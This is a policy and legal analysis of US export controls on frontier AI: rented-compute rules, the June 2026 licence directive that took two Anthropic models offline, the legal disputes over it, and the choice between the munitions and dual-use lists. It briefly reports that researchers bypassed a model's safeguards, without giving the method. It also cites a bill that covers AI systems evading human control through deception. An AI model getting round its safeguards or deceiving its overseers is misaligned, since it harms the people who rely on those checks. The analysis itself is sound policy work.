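The bureau justifies the new control on military grounds, arguing that rented computing power can train and run models that help an adversary design weapons, spy on networks or spread disinformation. A control on weights takes effect once a model exists and someone wants to send it abroad, whereas a control on chips can make the model harder to train in the first place and later limit how much anyone can do with a copy.

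Chips are easier to regulate than weights. Nobody can copy a chip, and a data centre can stop renting it out. The bureau also does not have to decide which models are dangerous or compare a closed model with the best open one. Most importantly, publishing a model's weights does not defeat a control on chips, because anyone who downloads them still needs hardware to run the model at scale.

The threshold is low enough to matter for frontier training. Take 750 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 35% utilisation:

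750 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.6 × 10^17 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (2.6 × 10^17) ≈ 3.8 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 12 years

A Chinese company that stayed just below the line at one data centre would need about 12 years to train a model that met the old weights threshold. But it could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, which used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, in about five months. The control would slow the largest training runs much more than the efficient ones.

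It does less to stop people from running a model they already have. A model with a hundred billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits easily in the memory of one server with eight H100s, and a customer can rent 94 such servers without exceeding the threshold. Someone with a stolen model could therefore run dozens of instances on rented chips. An army that wanted to keep its data private would be unlikely to rent chips.

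The control's effect on military users therefore depends on how many chips they can get at home. In January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of certain chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The new policy limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access. If Chinese buyers can fill their own data centres on those terms, restrictions on rented chips in Malaysia matter less.

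Dropping the weights control also opened a gap. The new control does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a Virginia data centre, because the chips have not left the country. Such a company could train a model there and copy the weights to Beijing. Under the January 2025 rule, that copy would have needed a licence.

The November rule does deal with some transfers of finished models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau counts computing power as provided "for" a Chinese company when a non-Chinese customer uses it to train a model for that company or to supply the company with one. The rule therefore covers a Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to build a model for a Chinese client. But the rule restricts the chips, so it does not apply if the start-up trains the model in the United States.

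The new approach may also be on weaker legal ground. Sending a weights file abroad is plainly an export, but the bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau later supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer authority, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule.

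The bureau's answer is to regulate the chips and how their holders use them. It also claims that its 2023 chip rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power, and advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules this as a retroactive ban, since many companies had understood that renting computing power was legal.

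The repeal of 4E091 left the government with some means of restricting weights. In June 2026, while the bureau was still declining to enforce that entry, the government issued its directive on two Anthropic models.

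## The June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to two of its models. The letter did not add anything to the control list. It was what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, in which the government informs one company that specified exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

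### Eighteen days in June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block misuse such as hacking. It lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave that version to a much smaller group. Customers used both over the internet and never received the weights.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump issued an executive order on frontier models. It set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

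Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon reportedly took its concerns to the administration. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and gave it about 90 minutes to comply. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, with criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's staff. Under the regulations, foreign nationals are people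 who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, as well as entities incorporated abroad.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Americans lost access too, although the letter did not cover them. In principle Anthropic could have applied for licences, but it served hundreds of millions of people and could hardly apply for each foreign user, so the licence requirement worked as a ban on Fable 5.

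The two sides then negotiated for two weeks. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the requirement only for Mythos 5, and only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as US bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline.

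Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement in a third letter on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic had committed itself to three things:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before others find them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CyberScoop reported that Anthropic expected the filter to flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Lutnick kept the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer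 Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the directive, objects that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Both times, Lutnick narrowed or removed the requirement instead of granting licences under it, so the episode gives no example of what a licence for model access would contain.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which deals with military intelligence, and section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which deals with emerging technology.

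Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users and uses in a defined group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to such a user or serve such a use. A letter about sales to a front company for Chinese military intelligence would clearly fall under this section. Lutnick's letter was broad enough to also cover a Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 in Toronto and a French engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco.

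The government's best reply is that the provision covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in a Canadian's name, and Anthropic admitted that it could not verify nationality. In January 2025, the bureau gave a similar reason for its worldwide licence requirement on weights.

This argument is weaker for access than for weights. A Canadian customer has no copy of the model to pass on, and Anthropic can close an account it finds to be false. The argument is weaker still for Anthropic's foreign staff. Some of them may handle the weights and could leak them, but the company knows who they are and where they are from. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to the French engineer counts as an export to France, which is not a country of concern.

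In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thinks that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gives the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use. The provision supports a narrower letter, perhaps one requiring identity checks or blocking users in the named countries, but it is hard to see how it supports the one Lutnick sent.

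Section 4817 is a better basis for a worldwide requirement, though it raises two other problems. It authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and neither Mayer Brown nor the *Harvard Law Review* essay on the directive describes the section as limited to particular countries.

One issue is procedure. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, wrote that the law requires agencies to consult each other and give public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether the department had done so. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because is-informed letters do not necessarily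 go through the process used for licences. His answer was about is-informed letters in general and does not settle whether section 4817 has requirements of its own.

The other problem is whether a model is "technology". The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified the items for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary. This objection is weaker for weights, which the bureau had classified as technology in January 2025. But Lutnick's letter named the "model", and Mayer Brown thinks that controlling a model separately from its weights or source code would be a first.

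The export control list had an entry for model weights, 4E091, at the time. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the entry as already rescinded, but it stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November. Enforcing it would not have done what Lutnick wanted, because the January 2025 rule that created it did not restrict API access and exempted the foreign staff of American companies. Even if the two models met the compute threshold, enforcement would have cut off none of Fable 5's users. On the podcast ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire said it was odd that the administration was declining to enforce existing controls on models while imposing new ones.

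### Whether using a model is an export

The legal dispute depends mostly on what counts as the export. Rozenshtein separates three possibilities, which would reach very different groups of people.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the weights | Anthropic's foreign staff who work with the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
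| Giving a particular answer | Foreign users whose answers help them develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks | Most answers do nothing of the kind |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | The bureau has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

Model weights fit export law best, but Rozenshtein warns that controlling weights alone could still do harm, because it might shut out some of the researchers who were needed to fix the safeguards.

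The government could also, in principle, control a model's answers. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user working code for breaking into a power company, that code might be information necessary for using a controlled item, which would make the answer a controlled export. Help with drafting a lease would not be controlled. Because this kind of control would apply answer by answer, the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign use by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disagreed about. *Harvard Law Review* adds that Lutnick's letter did not mention answers.

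That leaves use of the model itself. The deemed export rules apply to a "release" of technology, and the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A person who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer but learns nothing directly about the weights, architecture or source code.

The bureau had also answered companies' questions about remote computing in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, its consistent view was that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the old reading no longer held, though an agency can change its reading of its own rules, and none of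 the opinions concerned a program that could write attack code on request.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction, but the bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think the bureau lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also write bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. Even if the bill had become law, the government would still have had to show that the model was an item subject to the regulations.

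The government's most interesting argument would be that access to a model slowly releases its technology through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. A Chinese laboratory that sends Fable 5 millions of questions and trains its own model on the replies obtains some of Fable 5's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic has complained about this practice.

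*Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards, slowly and imperfectly, from object code, which computers run, to something like the source code, which people can read. Yet the bureau's deemed-export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, it argues, a chatbot's answer should not count as a release just because someone could use it for distillation. The comparison is good but incomplete, because someone who distils a model does not need to reconstruct its weights to get what they want.

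Critics of the directive have also suggested that Fable 5 falls under an exemption for software that its maker has distributed widely. This is hard to reconcile with their main argument. If users never receive the model, Anthropic has not distributed it to them, however many users there are.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, went further. He wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving its customers, though few companies would risk that with 90 minutes' notice and a threat of prosecution.

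Other statutes would not have helped much. The emergency powers law that the Treasury uses for sanctions covers some services, and the Treasury already bars certain cloud services to Russia. But that law protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. *Harvard Law Review* also finds nothing in the Treasury's system that closely matches an is-informed letter.

### The lawsuit

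Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, took these questions to court. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal court in Washington and asked a judge to set the directive aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party.

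According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law, and that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* within days of the withdrawal. No court has therefore ruled on the directive or on the government's claim that using a model can be an export, and the bureau could make that claim again.

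### The argument over the risk

The administration presented the directive as a last resort against a company that would not act. Sacks said the bypass made a working "cyber weapon" possible and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of what could happen if the model spread. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments. When the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire.

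Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a small number of minor, already known flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to come from a statute with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

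Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the finding, but outside experts gave the company some support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and some said they used other models for similar work every day. If they are right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers and took a useful tool away from defenders. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy, also said that defenders had lost a useful tool, and added that the episode had angered Europeans.

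The government may have had better evidence than it released. Kessler said the government makes independent assessments, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical details, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. The four House members asked for the test results by 26 June, along with an answer on whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. Whether other models have them matters more than the details of the bypass, because banning one of several equally capable models mainly moves users, including hostile ones, to the others.

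Some critics accepted that there might have been a safety problem but objected to using export law to address it. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the directive was a safety intervention that used the wrong legal instrument, and that it targeted foreigners only because export law was what the government had available. Phillips-Robins wanted the administration to ask Congress for a law on dangerous models. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the withdrawal but said the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he too thought that Congress would have to set standards if the government wanted to switch frontier models on and off.

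### A military provision for a cyber problem

Nobody in the government publicly named a foreign army or intelligence service that was using either model. By every account, including the administration's, a weakness in a commercial product's safeguards prompted the letter. The military-intelligence provision gave Lutnick a quick way to respond.

The military concern could still be genuine. Intelligence services look for unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, and a model that helps criminals do this would help those services too. But almost any strong general-purpose model has some use to an intelligence service. If that is enough for a worldwide licence requirement, the provision no longer separates military items from others, and the government can apply it to whichever developer it chooses.

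The terms of the withdrawal support the same conclusion. Anthropic promised to improve its safeguards, cooperate on standards and report malicious activity. These measures would hinder a teenage hacker as much as a foreign intelligence officer. The published terms do not commit Anthropic to checking whether a customer works for a foreign military, and Lutnick restored foreign users' access without requiring a licence.

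In a separate dispute, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by moving to put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, celebrated the June directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude Anthropic. A divided panel of a federal appeals court later let the exclusion stand, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The administration was therefore restricting foreign users of Anthropic's models on military-intelligence grounds while fighting the company over limits on how US forces could use them, which the directive did not address.

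The shutdown showed that a government can quickly stop access to a closed model. Anthropic cut off users worldwide within hours, which it could not have done if it had published the models' weights.

### Later models

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, under a less restrictive arrangement. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that it had shown the model to the government and, at the government's request, would release it first to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process under the June executive order, and said that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

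The release of GPT-5.6 was based on a request, and OpenAI announced no licence requirement. But the bureau sends is-informed letters privately, so outsiders might not know if another developer had received one. The House members also asked about this. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities, while Gizmodo cited a report that officials were considering a wider system based on export law.

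The two approaches are hard to separate. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the executive order. Spencer Fane concludes that this makes a voluntary framework coercive in practice, and Kessler's remark gives that conclusion considerable support. The order also gave security officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer outside that process would have trouble predicting whether its next model would prompt a letter.

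Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach. The bureau could identify the technical features it considers concerning, then publish a control on models that have them, using a holding category for items not yet on any list.

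## Munitions list or dual-use list

Mayer Brown suggested 0Y521 for frontier models, a holding category on the Commerce Control List for items that do not yet have their own entry. The government could instead write a permanent Commerce entry for weights, as it did with 4E091, or put them on the State Department's munitions list alongside missiles and machine guns. The choice would affect who may work on a model, where its developer may keep copies, and what foreign companies may do with products built on it.

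### The test for each list

The eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* places an item on the munitions list if it matches an existing entry or performs as well as something already listed. The State Department can also add a new item that gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage" and therefore warrants control. It puts such items in Category XXI until it amends another category to cover them.

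Some weights probably belong on the munitions list already. According to National Law Review's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026), if a developer builds or adapts a model specially for a listed weapon, the weights may be "technical data", the munitions rules' term for information needed to design, make or operate a weapon. Software that picks out targets or guides a missile is unlikely to be treated as a separate commercial product. The weights of a general-purpose model don't fit the entry for any listed weapon, so the munitions list would have to cover them under Category XXI.

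A company that is unsure which list covers its product can ask the State Department for a ruling, and officials first consult the Departments of Defense and Commerce. For Category XXI, the eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* directs them to consider what the item does, how well it performs, and how other countries control it. The last factor would count against putting model weights on the munitions list as long as other governments treat them as civilian goods.

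On the Commerce list, officials judge military value when they write the entry. The bureau and other departments decide that a class of items needs control and describe it in technical terms, and a company then only has to compare its product with the description. A developer could check whether its model fell under 4E091 largely by counting training operations, without anyone having to find that the particular model would help an army.

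The 0Y521 category falls between the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security intended it as the equivalent of Category XXI, with some limitations, for items such as emerging technologies (Federal Register, 2012). Under the bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, an item qualifies if it gives the United States "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage", or for foreign policy reasons. Commerce decides, but Defense and State must agree. "Significant" is a lower bar than "critical", and the foreign policy ground requires no military finding.

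An item stays in this temporary category for a year, which the bureau can extend while the United States asks other governments to adopt the same control. McBride and Palmeri list its five codes, which include 0D521 for software and 0E521 for technology. In January 2020 the bureau put software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data into 0D521, and required a licence for every destination except Canada. That software did one recognisable job, whereas to list a frontier model the bureau would have to name particular models or describe a whole class by its abilities.

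### One model under three regimes

Suppose a company in Seattle has trained Model E, a closed general-purpose model, with 5 × 10^26 operations. It drafts contracts well and is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The table shows how it would be controlled under each list, assuming the Commerce entry has the same terms as the January 2025 rule.

| Situation | Munitions list (Category XXI) | Commerce entry like 4E091 | Holding category (0Y521) |
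|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer in Seattle, now a Canadian and formerly a Chinese citizen, handles the weights | Export to Canada and China, which State would normally refuse | No licence, under the exemption for staff | Export to Canada, so no licence |
| A German hospital group wants its own copy | State Department approval | No licence if storage meets the security standards | Licence, decided case by case |
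| Foreign customers use the model through an API | Probably needs approval as a defence service | No licence | Unsettled |
| A French firm sells a product containing the weights to a Brazilian bank | US approval for the resale | Licence, unless the weights are a small part of the product's value | Licence, with the same possible exception |
| A Chinese company wants a copy | Refusal as a matter of policy | Presumption of denial | Case by case, with refusal likely |

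The first row matters most to AI companies, because the munitions rules count past citizenships and US policy is to refuse munitions exports to China. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) estimate that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They expect that removing these researchers would send talent abroad and make the United States less competitive. The Commerce rules already make it somewhat harder to employ foreign staff. Lawfare points out that a company may need a licence to show a foreign employee test results in which a model explains how to modify a pathogen.

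Under both sets of rules, storing an unclassified file on a foreign server is not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end, to a set standard, and keeps it out of certain countries, including China and Russia. Model E's developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup in Ireland, but it could not run the model there on the same terms, because ordinary servers have to decrypt the weights to use them. To serve European customers from Frankfurt, it would generally need State Department approval if the model were a munition, and a licence if it were in 0Y521. Under the January 2025 terms, it could serve them from its own secure data centre without a licence.

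The munitions rules have exemptions for close allies. Canada has long had one, and since 2024 Australia and Britain have had another, which covers approved companies and agencies and excludes some sensitive technology. An Australian defence contractor might qualify, but an Australian bank ordinarily would not. Model E's civilian customers in allied countries would therefore be worse off than under licence exception AIA, where eligibility depended on where a company was based and how it stored the weights.

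The munitions rules also continue to cover a listed item after someone builds it into another product, however small a part it is. Under the looser Commerce rules, a foreign-made product is generally exempt if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% if it is going to one of the most heavily sanctioned countries. Officials wrote this rule for components, and it doesn't suit a file of weights well. If the French firm's buyer can copy the complete file out of the product, the bureau has good reason to treat the sale as a transfer of the weights.

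Model E's developer would have to register with the State Department even if it never exported anything, because the requirement covers all manufacturers of defence articles in the United States. The department can revoke a licence without notice whenever it considers this "advisable". It also regards its licensing decisions as exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies in court.

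Munitions status might also settle the question the June directive left open. The State Department controls "defense services", which include helping a foreigner use a listed item. Running Model E for a customer in Toronto looks like such help, even if the customer receives no weights. The department would then have to approve foreign use of an ordinary chatbot, and an exemption broad enough to avoid this would remove much of the reason for choosing the munitions list.

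### Encryption as a munition

The United States has already put one widely used civilian technology, encryption, on its munitions list. For most of the Cold War, encryption was used mainly by armies, diplomats and spies, and the State Department licensed it as a weapon. By the early 1990s, banks and software companies needed it too.

The government's main concern was the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. An n-bit key has 2^n possible values, so an attacker who tries them all faces about 1.1 trillion at 40 bits and 65,536 times as many at 56 bits. At 128 bits the search is infeasible. From 1992 companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a quick review, while stronger products generally needed a munitions licence. The browser company Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995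 Damien Doligez, a French student, used idle computers to break a message from the export version in eight days.

The control was also failing to keep strong encryption inside the United States. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. In 1994 the State Department ruled that a disk containing encryption source code was a munition but that a textbook containing the same code could be exported freely, so anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the code.

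In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list. Companies still needed licences to export strong encryption. For two years, the Commerce Department let them export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop systems that would let the government recover keys. Clinton also ordered that the control not be relaxed because similar products were available abroad.

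That position lasted about three years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products the same year. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review, except to a few countries it accused of supporting terrorism. It also let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government. Encryption stayed on the Commerce list, and in 2021 the bureau was still adjusting the licence exception that covers most encryption exports (Federal Register, 2021).

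Several pressures made the strict control untenable. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and by 1999 a survey at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Ordinary people needed strong encryption to shop online, and the controls faced lawsuits over whether code was protected speech. CEPA cites the Center for Data Innovation, another Washington think tank, which says the controls left innocent internet users abroad less secure and hurt American competitiveness, with little evidence that they worked. Intelligence agencies would reply that their successes were secret and that slowing the spread of strong encryption by a few years was valuable. Some of the damage lasted much longer than the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, which let attackers break into connections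 between modern browsers and servers.

### Where the comparison with weights holds

Encryption software and model weights are both files that anyone can copy perfectly. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, treats the encryption disputes as having settled that the government can control intangible code, so the fact that weights are only numbers is not by itself an objection to controlling them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

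Hospitals, banks and programmers want frontier models for the same ordinary civilian reasons that businesses wanted secure connections. A munitions listing would make American models harder to buy than foreign ones, and foreign customers would turn to alternatives that already exist. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

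Frontier model weights are much harder and more expensive to produce than encryption software. One programmer wrote PGP from published mathematics, but nobody can work out a frontier model's weights from a textbook, and few companies can afford the training run that produces them. The State Department could not have kept strong encryption scarce in 1994 because the knowledge was already public, whereas the weights of a closed model are secret.

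How much this difference helps depends on how far behind the downloadable alternatives are. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. One leaderboard is weak evidence of general ability, but these results suggest that a weights control protects a lead of months, whereas the encryption control protected almost none.

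Export controls on encryption also weakened Americans' own security, a problem that controls on weights do not have. Two people need compatible software to exchange a secret message, so an American with the 128-bit browser got only a 40-bit connection to a foreign website that had nothing stronger. By contrast, refusing a Brazilian bank a copy of Model E leaves the American version as strong as before. Americans did lose Fable 5 in June 2026, but only as a side effect.

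### Proposals that compare weights to weapons

Politicians and researchers often compare frontier AI to nuclear weapons, but the detailed proposals mostly avoid the munitions list. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), proposes that governments treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Governments would license each sale, record where every chip is and carry out inspections to catch smuggling. The paper applies these controls to chips because they are physical objects that officials can count.

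Hendrycks and colleagues compare weights to secret information about weapons of mass destruction. To keep weights from terrorists and from insiders who might leak them, companies would vet staff, limit access to people who need it, and get help from intelligence agencies against hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to protect weights against the most capable states, because the necessary security could take years to build and would drive away foreign researchers. A munitions listing aimed at China would therefore seek protection that they doubt is achievable.

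Their firmest proposal on weights is that governments agree never to release the weights of models that match an expert virologist, in an agreement patterned on the treaty against biological weapons. They prefer liability to licensing as a way to regulate developers' safeguards. They argue that good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up, so the law should presume that a developer is partly responsible if someone uses its model to cause great harm.

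The closest proposal in Congress was the ENFORCE Act, which Representative Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced with three colleagues from both parties in May 2024. In remarks published by the committee, he compared AI to the Manhattan Project and said the bill would stop exports of "military-grade AI systems" to adversaries, but the bill would have amended the Commerce Department's dual-use statute.

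The *ENFORCE Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) includes weights in its definition of an AI system and uses no compute threshold. It covers systems with abilities that pose a serious risk to national security, such as making it much easier to build a chemical or biological weapon, automating cyberattacks on many kinds of target, or evading human control through deception. A system counts even if its developer has added safeguards, so Fable 5's filters would not have excluded it. A system also counts if someone could foreseeably modify it to have these abilities. The definition was to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own, within a year, in consultation with State, Defense and Energy.

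The bill would also have let the president require licences for services relating to covered systems, which would probably have included API access. McCaul said it would not affect open-source models. The text as introduced contains no such exemption, though the committee amended the bill before approving it 43 to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

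McCaul had argued that the bureau "lacks the clear legal authority" to control exports of AI systems. Eight months later, the bureau created 4E091 without the bill. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing the creation and spread of frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. The bureau's action is compatible with that conclusion, because controlling the export of a file requires much less legal authority than licensing the creation of a model.

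In 2026 Congress took up the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models. The bill's findings count the unauthorised acquisition of weights as a form of this extraction. A House committee approved the bill on 22 April, a week after its introduction, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June Representative Bill Huizenga filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee to add it to a larger bill. The Act's findings describe closed models as valuable American property whose loss would harm national security, but do not call them arms.

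The day before the Anthropic directive, David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee that Anthropic's Mythos model had highlighted both the risks and opportunities of frontier AI in fields such as cyber. He urged the senators to take up a package of bills to strengthen export controls. The bills would again have worked through the Commerce Department's system.

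### The case for a munitions listing

Supporters of a munitions listing first have to show that a frontier model gives an army or intelligence service a critical advantage. The best evidence comes from hacking, where a model that finds unknown software flaws could do work that used to require scarce experts. A second argument draws on tests reported by Just Security. The Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in the munitions rules, asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of listed weapon, and every model produced information that would probably count as munitions technical data.

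Neither point clearly meets the "critical" standard. A technical library also holds information useful to weapons makers, and the tests do not show how much an army with its own engineers would gain. In hacking, the advantage shrinks when other countries have similar models. The State Department would need evidence that a particular model gives a critical advantage over what foreign forces can already get. The Commerce Department would need to show only a "significant" advantage under 0Y521, and the public evidence on cyber abilities comes much closer to supporting that.

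Most of the features that make Commerce controls seem too weak for something this dangerous were policy choices. The controls allow broad exceptions, consider only a person's latest nationality, and, under the January 2025 rule, did not cover API access. The bureau could write an entry with no exceptions for allies and strict conditions for staff, and Congress could give it power over remote access. A strict entry would provide much of what a munitions listing offers, and the bureau could relax it later without moving the item to another department, as the government had to do to relax encryption controls.

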